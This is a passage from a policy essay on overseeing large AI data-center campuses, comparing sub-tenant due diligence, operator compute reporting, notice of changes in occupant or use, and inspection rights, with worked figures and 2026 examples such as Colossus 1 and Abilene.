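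A check on a known lab must be far more likely to find an undisclosed sub-tenant than an impostor, because labs have ordinary commercial reasons to share capacity and nobody has such a reason to pretend to be OpenAI. The skeptics' best argument, that the check almost never finds anything, holds for impostors, where the odds might be one in a million. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a lab has let an outside company use 760 chips' worth of its campus without telling the operator, and that asking about sub-tenants would reveal one such case in five. The check would then find something at about one campus in 500. All of these figures are invented, including the one in a million. There are also fewer than 500 such campuses, so an official might wait a long time for a result, and most of the sub-tenants found would be harmless.

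### Who answers for it afterwards

A check that finds nothing can still matter later in court. The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which under US export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. Officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. The bureau has long told companies not to "self-blind", but its guidance lets a seller who sees no warning signs rely on what the customer says, unless the regulations expressly require more.

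A well-known American lab shows few warning signs, so under the ordinary standard an operator could accept the lab's word that it was the only user, or never ask. If a sub-tenant later turned out to be a front for a barred company, the operator could truthfully say it hadn't known, and without knowledge there might be no violation.

An express duty to ask removes that defense. An operator that never asked has broken the rule, whatever the truth about the sub-tenant. If it asked and the lab disclosed the sub-tenant, the operator knew. If the lab answered falsely, the blame shifts to the lab, which has lied in writing. This argument holds even if the chance of finding anything is very low, because the duty is meant to make someone responsible when something goes wrong. It is also the main reason to question the operator as well as the lab, because the operator can cut off the machines and has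 a reason to do so if it might be liable.

One weakness of the argument is that an operator can meet a duty to ask by collecting a signed form each year, which may protect the operator more than it informs the government. Much also depends on enforcement, as it did with the banks before 1985. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the bureau is already stretched by policing hardware exports.

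An operator may also be unable to get some ownership information. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), on the bureau's 50 percent ownership rule, warns that no commercial screening tool adds up stakes held by parties on different US lists, and that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may forbid companies to collect the ownership data at all. These problems would affect an operator in Malaysia more than one in Ohio, but a lab with investors around the world could face them too.

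### Whether any of this is an identity check

A skeptic could reply that none of these examples is about identity. Tracing a parent company, asking about sub-tenants and reviewing log-ins are due diligence or monitoring, and the original complaint was only that checking OpenAI's name is pointless. The skeptic is right under the three-layer definition, and conceding this doesn't weaken the defenders' case. Most of the disagreement then disappears, because the skeptics are criticizing identification while the defenders are arguing for due diligence.

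American officials and lawyers use the labels inconsistently, so the labels do not help much. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal put beneficial owners inside a "customer identification program". Banks collect the same information under a rule named for due diligence, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), which covers changes the Treasury bureau proposed this November. The January 2026 chip rule uses "Know Your Customer" for procedures to keep unauthorized users off the machines, which is closer to monitoring. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026), a note for companies that may have to comply, lists "enhanced due diligence" and "customer verification" as separate tasks.

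The inconsistency matters in practice when someone drafts a law. If a statute only required operators to verify their customer's identity, SB Energy could comply by filing OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, and both the operator and the government could report that the customer had passed. For the check to reveal anything new about a known tenant, the statute would have to require operators to identify the signing company and its ultimate parent, investors above a stated share, every company that can use more than a set amount of capacity, and the affiliates that can log in.

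In cases like Apex, a second question would have told officials something important, but the customer was Chinese and the provider was little known. When the hidden user was a famous American lab, as with CoreWeave and Google, the press found out anyway and no one was alarmed. Someone who expects labs to keep using nearly all their own capacity can reasonably see the extra questions as a low-effort precaution at best. But Altman's interest in selling compute is a reason to expect the answers to become less predictable over a 20-year lease.

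## The case for reporting compute instead

Asking about owners and sub-tenants can show who else has a share in a campus, but the tenant will do most of the computing there. When the tenant is a known lab, an official is more likely to want to know how much compute it uses, how it splits that between training and inference, and when it starts an unusually large training run. Advocates of compute reporting would have companies report this directly. The operator is an obvious company to ask because it already has to measure much of this to bill customers and keep the machines running.

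### What an operator can measure

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe what a compute provider can learn about a customer's work without reading the customer's code or data. They interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and reviewed the privacy policies of companies such as Amazon, CoreWeave and Fluidstack. The table gives their findings on technical data.

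| Data | Does the operator already collect it? | Can the tenant disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the cluster healthy | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some operators do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No, and operators usually can't look | Not applicable |

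Multiplying billed hours by chip speed, as Egan and Heim suggested, gives only the most computing a customer could have done. To estimate what the customer actually did, an operator needs measurements. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they execute, and an operator can also track how fast data moves in and out of a chip's memory. Traffic between machines helps show which ones are working together, because machines that exchange a lot of data are probably running the same job. Even this estimate is only an upper limit for any one job, since the operator can't be sure that every operation it counts belonged to that job.

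Power draw is easy to meter but can be a misleading measure of compute. A chip uses much more electricity when it is working than when it is idle, but its power use does not rise in proportion to its computing speed. Power use also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's projections for the New Mexico campus imply about 340 watts per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 needs around 1,300 watts, counting its share of the server, so someone estimating the site's compute from its power would come out too low by a factor of nearly four if they assumed it held H100s. The campus will also have up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, so a power company's records might show little of the campus's electricity use.

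How much an operator could report depends on which machines it runs. If Oracle runs the computers in New Mexico, it can probably see everything in the table except the last row. If SB Energy only keeps the power and cooling going in Ohio, it can see little besides the site's electricity use. If a law required it to report chip-hours, it would have to get the numbers from OpenAI.

### Telling training from inference

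The simplest test uses only the number of chips a customer has and how they are connected. Heim and colleagues suggested that in 2024 a customer asking for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. That helps an operator with thousands of customers pick out the few that deserve a closer look. The test adds no information at a campus with one tenant, because the chips and the network are the same every day and everyone already expects the tenant to train models on them.

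A finer test distinguishes training from inference by their patterns of chip activity and network traffic. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate. They exchange data in regular patterns that depend on how the developer has divided the model among them, and little data passes to or from the internet. The load from inference should rise and fall with user demand, and users' requests and the model's answers have to cross the site's outside connections.

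The evidence that software can recognize such patterns is encouraging but thin. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. Those classifiers sorted jobs among ten model architectures, a different task from separating training from inference. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on other kinds of high-performance computing, some using only power draw. Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator.

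Suppose a campus runs 1,000 large jobs a year, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of the frontier runs and 5 percent of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs along with about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six of its alarms would be false. These mistakes are easier to correct at a single-tenant campus than elsewhere, because the operator can call the tenant and ask. Heim and colleagues propose a similar process, in which the customer declares what it is running, the software checks the declaration, and the operator follows up where the result is unclear. The operator also has only one customer's work to learn, probably on only a few types of chip.

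Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from inference. Labs now use it heavily after pre-training, the long first stage of training. A model produces large numbers of attempts at a task, and the developer's software scores them and adjusts the model. Producing the attempts is inference as far as chip activity shows, although the results never leave the company, so an operator that relied on chip activity could easily classify such a run as inference. Traffic leaving the site would be a better clue, though it would be harder to interpret if a lab spread the work over several sites. Heim and colleagues rated classification as likely feasible for large-scale inference and pre-training, but warned that the patterns would change as algorithms and hardware did. An operator's estimate of the split between training and inference is therefore probably good enough to contradict a grossly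 false declaration, but not good enough to rely on alone.

### How fast a campus passes a threshold

The amount of compute is easier to establish than its type. The calculation is

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds,

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. With the H100's 16-bit speed rounded to 10^15 FLOP/s, 100,000 of the chips at 30 percent utilization manage

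100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s,

so they reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order on AI, in about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days. The 5.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for New Mexico would manage about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s and get there in 18 hours.

The result depends on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimated that 60,000 H100s would need 90 days at 34 percent utilization to reach 10^26. They must have assumed a slower chip, because at the H100's 16-bit peak the same cluster would finish in about 57 days. The number format also matters. Epoch AI rates the New Mexico campus at 1.01 × 10^22 operations a second, but that counts 8-bit operations, which a chip can do about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At that rate and the same 30 percent utilization, the campus would pass 10^26 in about nine hours. If a law didn't specify the format,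 two honest operators could report figures that differ by a factor of two for the same work.

None of this matters much to a threshold on total use. The New Mexico campus would cross such a threshold on its first day and use about 480 times that amount each year. The threshold was reasonable in 2023. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, supported it because no existing model had used that much compute and the next generation probably would. Passing it therefore identified a customer as a frontier developer. If the customer is OpenAI, a report that it passed the threshold only confirms that its computers are running.

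A running total has a similar problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's FLOP twice a year. For New Mexico, each report would show around 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP. An official could get roughly the same number by multiplying Epoch AI's chip count by a guess at utilization. If true utilization is between 20 and 50 percent, the operator's figure would improve on an estimate that was already right to within a factor of 2.5. The improvement would be useful, particularly for sites that outside researchers haven't counted, but the figure would measure only how much compute the lab uses.

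A much higher threshold would be informative again for a while. The whole New Mexico campus would need about 76 days to reach 10^28 FLOP, so a single run of that size would be significant. But someone would have to be willing to keep raising the threshold. A trigger based on the lab's own record would adjust by itself. The operator would report when one job uses more chips, or more total compute, than any earlier job at the site. Suppose OpenAI had never used more than 300,000 chips at once in New Mexico and then started a job on 2 million. At 30 percent utilization, that job would use about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP within a week, and the operator could notice the jump on the first day.

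A useful report would give the number of chips installed and running, by type, and the share of chip-hours that went to training, inference and other work, with the lab's declaration next to the operator's estimate. It would also give the size and start date of the largest job. Heim and colleagues would include the rate of computing as well as the total, to catch developers that split a run between providers. Anthropic and OpenAI spread their work over several operators for ordinary reasons, so no single operator can add up a lab's sites, and whoever receives the reports would have to do it.

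### What the United States used to require

The United States had an early form of compute reporting for a little under 15 months. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order behind part of the proposed cloud rule, required it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the resulting models, and the results of their safety tests. Companies that owned or were building a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, with fast enough networking, had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

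The cluster threshold equals 100,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Heim and colleagues noted that it would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models. Their example of 60,000 chips running for 90 days would have fallen below it.

Under that order, Oracle, which owned the chips, would have reported the New Mexico campus, and OpenAI would have reported its training runs. Oracle's report would have contained roughly what Epoch AI now publishes from satellite images and permits. Neither company would have had to explain how the campus's computing time was divided, and the order gave officials no method for checking a developer's account of a run. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to fill that gap by keeping records on American developers as well as foreign ones. To protect privacy, they suggested that a provider might report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds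 to suspect a violation. That would help catch a lab that hid a run, but it would leave officials unaware of a lawful run of record size, the event they would most want to know about at a site like New Mexico.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau proposed turning the two duties into quarterly reports. A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations a second, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, security and test results. It expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies. Because companies would have reported their plans, the bureau could have had warning of a large run before it began, which no measurement of the chips can give.

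The order's revocation in January 2025 ended both duties, and the bureau does not appear to have finalized the proposal. No general federal duty to report compute seems to have replaced it. Some states and the European Union now require labs to report, mostly about models and safety. The US government also collects a few totals for export control. For example, the January 2026 policy on selling chips to China limits an exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

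The closest existing rule to an operator's report may be a European one about energy. Heim and colleagues describe an EU requirement that owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their installed power, energy consumption and data traffic, among other things. The New Mexico campus would be 3,500 times that threshold. Officials would still need to know the type of chip to convert those figures into compute, but the requirement depends on the size of the site, regardless of the tenant.

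### A license waived in return for a report

The November 2026 rule, which mainly covers remote access by Chinese companies, also includes the kind of exchange that advocates of reporting have in mind. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. The bureau waives the license when the chips are going to a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the parties meet "certain reporting requirements".

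According to Morrison Foerster, the duty to report falls on the exporter, the re-exporter or the company making a transfer within the country. A company shipping chips can normally report what it sent, how many, where and to whom. Unless it also runs the data center, it can't report how heavily the chips are used or what they compute. So the report that earns the waiver will probably cover where the hardware is. That would help an official who worries about smuggling, but would be of little use to one who is monitoring a lab's training runs.

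The waiver also shows that reporting does not fully replace customer verification. A supplier shipping chips to Malaysia for OpenAI's use can skip the license only because OpenAI is American, so it has to establish that first, although this is easy in OpenAI's case. Morrison Foerster reads the waiver as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", and on that reading chips owned by a Malaysian landlord might qualify because OpenAI uses them. If so, a landlord would have a reason to name a famous American tenant, and a supplier would have a reason to check that the tenant was really going to use the machines.

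The bureau is evidently willing to accept information instead of requiring a license when it trusts the end user. None of this applies to a data center in the United States, where the supplier needs no license and so gains nothing by filing a report.

### Trade secrets

A lab could reasonably object that these figures are valuable to its competitors. Researchers usually respond to this concern by proposing aggregate figures. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could learn a lot from anonymized statistics on compute use, and Heim and Egan proposed that cloud companies report every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted for. That proposal would protect the smaller users it concerned well enough, but it can't protect the tenant of a single-tenant campus, because the site's total would reveal that tenant's compute.

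Some of the information is less secret than it sounds. Anthropic reportedly spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, which would pay for about 1.3 million H100s running continuously, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The true figure could easily be half or double that, since prices vary and the company also uses other chips, but a competitor with its own contracts can presumably make a better estimate. How a lab divides its compute between training and inference is more sensitive. The start of a record run is probably the most sensitive, because rivals could use it to guess when the next model will appear. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so investors would also value that information.

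Companies can report compute to the government without the reports being made public. The Defense Production Act restricts the release of information that companies submit in confidence, and a new statute could do the same. Heim and Egan wanted information to go only from companies to the government, partly to avoid antitrust problems. It is harder to keep information from the data center's operator. Amazon already has Anthropic's chip-hours at the sites it runs, so reporting them gives it nothing new. A declaration of which jobs were training runs would reveal more to a competitor, so Anthropic could send it straight to the government, where officials would compare it with Amazon's measurements.

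### Misleading totals

An accurate compute total can still mislead. The same 10^26 FLOP could train one large model or several small ones, or serve a popular chatbot for a day. A rise in the total might only mean that the lab has more customers. As algorithms improve, a training run could be important without using a record amount of compute. Heim and colleagues accept that compute is a blunt measure and want regulators to also look at other things, such as the type of training data, although an operator usually can't see that.

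A lab might also try to distort the figures deliberately. It can't do much about the number of chips or the hours on the bill, but it could make training look like inference by varying the load or adding pointless traffic. Heim and colleagues concede that classifiers would have to withstand this, and they expect such tricks to slow the work down. If the New Mexico campus costs $66.3 billion and lasts five years, three months of its time is worth about $3.3 billion, and a 10 percent slowdown over that period would waste $330 million. A lab with a strong motive might pay that, but it seems like a lot to spend on hiding a run that the law would probably allow anyway, so I expect careless or self-serving labels to be a bigger problem than disguise.

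### Whether an agency could use the reports

If 30 sites each reported a dozen figures a month, a year's data would be 4,320 numbers, which fit in one spreadsheet. Interpreting them takes people who know what normal use of a large cluster looks like, and few people outside the labs and cloud companies do. Heim and colleagues proposed a single office in the Commerce Department to deal with both AI developers and compute providers. They thought the office would need new legislation, because the Defense Production Act lets the government survey an industry but does not provide a continuing channel for reports and checks. The revocation of the executive order in 2025 is another argument for a statute, since a president can cancel such an order in a day.

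Officials would also need a way to act on the answer. The 2023 order tied reports of training runs to the results of safety tests, so officials at least knew whose test results to expect. Notice alone that a large run has started in New Mexico gives them no power over it. They could use the time before release to ask the lab about its plans, or to arrange for outside testers to examine the model. A run of about 90 days, like the one in Heim and colleagues' example, might be over before a quarterly report arrived, so notice of a record run would have to come within days of its start.

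## The case for notice when the occupant or use changes

Compute reports cover what a tenant does with a site. A separate proposal would make companies tell the government within days when a site's tenant, owner, scale or purpose changes. The argument for it is that leases are long. OpenAI's lease in Ohio runs for 20 years, and Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, puts the lease on the campus in Abilene, Texas, at 15. An identity check is correct when the operator makes it, but over the following 15 or 20 years the lab may leave, sublet or merge, the operator may sell the site, and somebody will almost certainly replace the chips. If the law requires a check only when the customer signs, the government's file in 2040 could still describe the site as it was in 2026.

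### How stable the tenancies are

The Abilene site changed purpose before it had any AI tenants. According to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026), developers first planned it for mining cryptocurrency and redesigned it after the release of ChatGPT. Crusoe, the developer, has since been putting up eight buildings there for Oracle and OpenAI, with about 1.2 gigawatts of capacity.

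In September 2025 the companies announced a possible 600-megawatt expansion nearby, according to Reuters' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) first reported on 6 March that they had dropped it, and attributed this to slow talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. By then Meta was considering the space. Nvidia had reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold it and keep a competitor's chips out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. The space eventually went to Microsoft, and on 27 March Crusoe (2026) announced a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft next to OpenAI's. O'Brien describes this as the project OpenAI had turned down.

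OpenAI had not finalized a lease on the expansion and never left a building it occupied, so a duty to report a change of tenant would not have applied until Microsoft signed. The first Microsoft building won't have power until mid-2027. Notice might still have cleared up some confusion. On 9 March Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but Tom's Hardware points out that the company's statement didn't address the expansion lease. Someone also circulated a fake LinkedIn post in which a supposed insider confirmed the story. A two-line filing from Crusoe would have settled the matter for officials.

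The clearest change of occupant happened at a site that was already running. Anthropic's competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX, originally used Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to The Standard's *Musks SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would take the whole site, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that evening. The deal covered more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, all available within the month, while xAI kept a separate cluster, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that SpaceX's AI unit still owns the chips and rates the site at about 276,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic took over the $12.9 billion data center without any chips having to move, so satellite images would have been little help in detecting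 the change.

SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out the site. It had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Nobody could have predicted these problems from a customer file.

Anthropic could also leave quickly. 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Anthropic's prospectus, puts its rent to SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Another lab could have the machines by the summer. On 11 November, unconfirmed posts on X claimed that Anthropic would not stay beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back, but that he expected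 things to go the other way. Google also rents computing from SpaceX, under a contract that becomes cancellable in 2027. Renting from competitors may become common, since SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) describes reported talks between Anthropic and Meta, another competitor.

Plans change more easily while a site is still under development. Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass were working on a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming for an unnamed customer. On 9 June 2026 Crusoe announced that it had paused construction at the customer's request (ServerNews, *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД*, 2026). Three days later Collins (2026), in *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*, linked the pause to Google, and on 6 November Crusoe announced that Google had bought the site. In Texas, Microsoft declined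 an optional 700 megawatts at a campus planned by the cloud company Nscale. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026) covered this on 5 November, but Microsoft had apparently decided well before then.

Oracle's dispute over the New Mexico site is a milder case. On 24 September Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blue Owl. Such a notice invokes a contract clause that excuses a company from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that Oracle wanted to be able to delay payments if the site missed its 2028 opening, not to leave. The occupant stayed the same, but these contracts already make companies write to each other when plans go wrong, so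 sending officials a copy would take little extra work.

| Change | When it happened | First public report | What earlier notice could have added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI drops the Abilene expansion | By early March 2026 | 6 March 2026 | Days or weeks, and an answer to Oracle's denial |
| Microsoft takes the space | By late March 2026 | 27 March 2026 | Perhaps weeks, over a year before any machine runs |
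| Anthropic takes over Colossus 1 | May 2026 | 6 May 2026 | Very little |
| Crusoe pauses the Wyoming site | By 9 June 2026 | 9 June; Google's name on 12 June | The customer's name, if it had signed |
| Oracle sends its New Mexico notice | By 24 September 2026 | 24 September 2026 | Nothing about the occupant |
| Microsoft declines Nscale's option | Well before November 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | Perhaps months, about space it never rented |
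| Google buys the Wyoming site | By 6 November 2026 | 6 November 2026 | Perhaps weeks |

On this record notice looks like a modest gain. Labs have mostly kept the buildings they had already leased, and the changes were mainly to options and plans. But the table can only include changes that somebody announced or leaked, so it gives no idea of how many went unnoticed. The record is also very short. Colossus 1 changed hands less than two years after it opened, and no campus of this size has got near the end of a 15-year lease. If a site has a 3 percent chance of changing its main occupant in any year (an invented figure), the chance that it happens at least once in 20 years is

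1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46 percent.

### The change-in-use clause in the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security included a narrow version of this idea in its November 2026 rule on remote access. If a data center abroad that has already received advanced chips starts providing a significant volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to a company that fails the rule's headquarters test, the change needs a license. This applies even if the chips don't move, because the change counts as an in-country transfer.

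A customer can also trigger the clause by renting more chips. If the threshold is about 760 H100s, the figure used earlier, a Chinese company that rents 700 in Malaysia is below it, but renting 60 more would require a license.

The owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer must get the license. Morrison Foerster notes that the clause binds whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale, so an operator can't avoid it by buying second-hand. Naming several possible applicants makes the rule hard to avoid, but where one company owns the chips and another runs them, each might assume the other has applied.

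The 90-day grace period covers only services that were already running when the rule came out. A data center that started serving a restricted customer on 18 November has until 17 February 2027, while one that started on 20 November needed a license first. An operator must obtain the license within the 90 days, not just apply for it, so one that files in late January depends on the bureau deciding quickly.

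The clause does little for anyone watching a known American lab. If Colossus 1 had been in Malaysia, its move from xAI to Anthropic would not have triggered the clause, since both companies are American. Doubling the site's size or switching it from inference to training would not have triggered it either. An operator that believes it has no restricted customers files nothing, so officials can't tell whether it checked and found no change or never checked.

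### What a workable duty would look like

A notice duty for large campuses could be lighter than the bureau's clause because nobody would need permission. One possible version would apply to sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order, and only once a tenant had signed.

| Trigger | Who notifies | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new main tenant, or a tenant's decision to leave | Operator | 30 days before the new tenant gets access; 5 days after either side cancels |
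| A sublease of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents | Tenant | 30 days before the sub-tenant gets access |
| A new ultimate parent or 25 percent owner of the tenant, operator or chip owner | The company with the new owner | 10 days after |
| Capacity 25 percent above the last figure filed | Operator | 30 days before the new chips start work |
| A move from inference to training | Tenant | 5 days after |

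Once a year the operator and the tenant would each also confirm that nothing else had changed, so that silence meant something.

A percentage limit for subleases would work badly at the largest sites. Five percent of the projected New Mexico campus would be 255,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all of Colossus 1. A fixed limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is easier to justify, because that many H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, just over the 2023 order's threshold for training runs. If the sub-tenant would fail the November rule's headquarters test, the limit should drop to 760 chips, the number used in that rule.

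Capacity should mean computing capacity, not megawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Rubin chips have five times the inference performance of the previous Blackwell generation, and Nvidia plans further generations in 2027 and 2028. An operator could multiply a site's computing capacity by replacing its chips, without adding a building or a power line.

A move to training is the weakest of the five triggers. A lab may change its mix of work every day, so the duty would need a crude definition, such as the first time one training job takes more than half the chips for a week. The duty falls on the tenant because operators can't reliably tell training from inference by watching the machines. The operator may still get a useful hint, since a site with SpaceX's networking problems would probably need new equipment before it could join a very large training run, and the operator would see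 it being installed.

The timing of notice matters most when the occupant is new. Requiring notice before a lease is signed would draw officials into negotiations that may fail, as Meta's did at Abilene. Notice thirty days before access avoids this and still gives officials time to repeat the ownership and sub-tenant checks. That wait would have been tight for Colossus 1, where Anthropic expected all the chips within a month, so the law should let officials shorten it when a tenant needs capacity quickly.

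The penalty for late notice has to reflect the rent. Anthropic will soon be paying SpaceX about $100 million a day, so a fine of $10,000 a day would be too small to matter to either company. A fine of one percent of the rent would be $1 million for each late day. But enforcement may matter more than the amount, as it did with the banks in 1985. Deliberately filing a false notice is already a crime, because it is lying to a federal agency.

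### Five years at an invented campus

Suppose a campus with 300,000 H100-equivalents opens in January 2027. A well-known company, Lab A, rents all of it and declares that it will run inference there.

| Date | Event | Identity check catches it? | Notice duty catches it? | Press probably has it anyway? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2027 | Lab A moves in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| September 2027 | A fund buys 40 percent of the operator | No | Yes | Yes |
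| March 2028 | Lab A sublets 12,000 chips to a robotics start-up | No | Yes | Perhaps not |
| November 2028 | The operator replaces half the chips with ones four times as fast | No | Yes | Only in part |
| June 2029 | Lab A lends 700 chips to a contractor | No | No | No |
| February 2030 | Lab A starts training its next model there | No | Yes, if Lab A is honest | No |
| October 2031 | Lab A leaves and its competitor Lab B moves in | Yes | Yes | Yes |

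Identity checks alone would reveal only the arrivals of Lab A and Lab B, which would both be in the news. Repeating the check every year wouldn't help, because the customer's name stays the same until 2031. The notice duty would reveal six of the seven events, but the example consists mostly of events the duty was written to cover. Notice would add the sublease, the full size of the upgrade (from 300,000 H100-equivalents to 750,000) and the start of training to what officials could learn from the news, which is a fairer measure of its value. An official would probably care most about the start of training, which is also the event whose reporting depends most on the lab's honesty.

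### Paperwork, secrecy and evasion

Six notices in five years is not much paperwork, and thirty such campuses would produce about 36 a year, plus the annual confirmations. The number would grow quickly if the duty to notify also covered plans. Crusoe alone has more than 6 gigawatts under contract and over 40 in its pipeline, and much of that pipeline will presumably change or never get built. This is the main reason to require notice only after a tenant has signed. The drawback is that officials would have learned about OpenAI's changed plans at Abilene from Bloomberg's reporting, not from a notice.

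Companies often don't name their tenants. In October Crusoe filed plans for two Texas data centers worth $4.8 billion without naming who would use them, although Meta might lease the capacity, according to *West Texas is getting another huge data center campus* (Udinmwen, 2026). SpaceX's quarterly report that month disclosed that a single unnamed customer had supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue, and the press identified the customer as Anthropic a week later. A confidential notice would tell officials the name without making it public. But a leak could be costly. Oracle's shares fell more than 3 percent on the day of the report about its New Mexico notice, so officials reading the notices would need the same trading limits as other officials with market-sensitive information.

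Splitting capacity is the obvious way around the duty. A lab could sublet 9,000 chips to each of four subsidiaries of the same company, so the limit has to apply to everything that goes to one ultimate parent. It should also apply across all of the lab's sites, whether or not a network links them. Only the tenant can calculate that total, because each operator sees only its own site. An operator could also expand by 20 percent four times and end up with about twice the capacity, so the expansion trigger counts from the last figure filed.

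A lab might also sell a service instead of subletting. If a partner can choose which jobs run on 20,000 chips, it makes little difference whether the contract calls the arrangement a lease or a service. The duty to give notice should leave out ordinary customers of a chatbot or a programming interface, because they can't make that choice.

The strongest objection to notice is that reporters usually learn of changes first. That has been true so far when the main tenant changes, and a government that only wanted to know who occupies the largest campuses could probably rely on news reports. Reporters are less likely to hear about a sublease or a new purpose, because nothing changes outside the building and neither party has much reason to announce it. Notice would therefore be most useful for these changes, and officials would depend heavily on the tenant to report them.

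## The case for access to inspect

Companies write their own compute reports and notices of change, so advocates of inspection think officials can rely on these documents only if somebody independent has a right to check them. If officials can never inspect, a lab risks little by reporting a record training run three months late. Heim and colleagues complained in 2024 that neither the US executive order on AI nor the EU's planned AI Act included practical arrangements for spot checks.

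*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven would send inspectors to data centers, while only two would require compute providers to verify their customers. But "inspection" covers very different kinds of access, and at a single-tenant campus no one company can grant them all.

| Access to | Who can grant it | What it could confirm | What it would miss |
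| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The building and its chips | Operator, and the tenant if it owns the chips | How many chips there are, of what type, and whether they work | Who uses them, and for what |
| Logs and bills | Operator for its own records, tenant for records of jobs and log-ins | Capacity supplied, hours of use, who pays | What the work was |
| The work on the machines | Tenant, with the operator's help to fit sensors | Whether activity matches what the lab declared | Whether the resulting model is dangerous |
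| The models | The lab alone | How a model behaves in tests | Models the lab keeps back |

### Counting chips and reading bills

The steps for counting chips are already familiar from export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a procedure in which the company first submits its inventory, with serial numbers and a rack map, and names the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the inventory and photograph what they find.

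An inspector can detect a large loss by checking a small random sample of chips. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Small losses take much larger samples to detect. If 760 chips were missing from a site with 5.1 million, an inspector would have to check about 20,000 to have the same chance of finding one missing.

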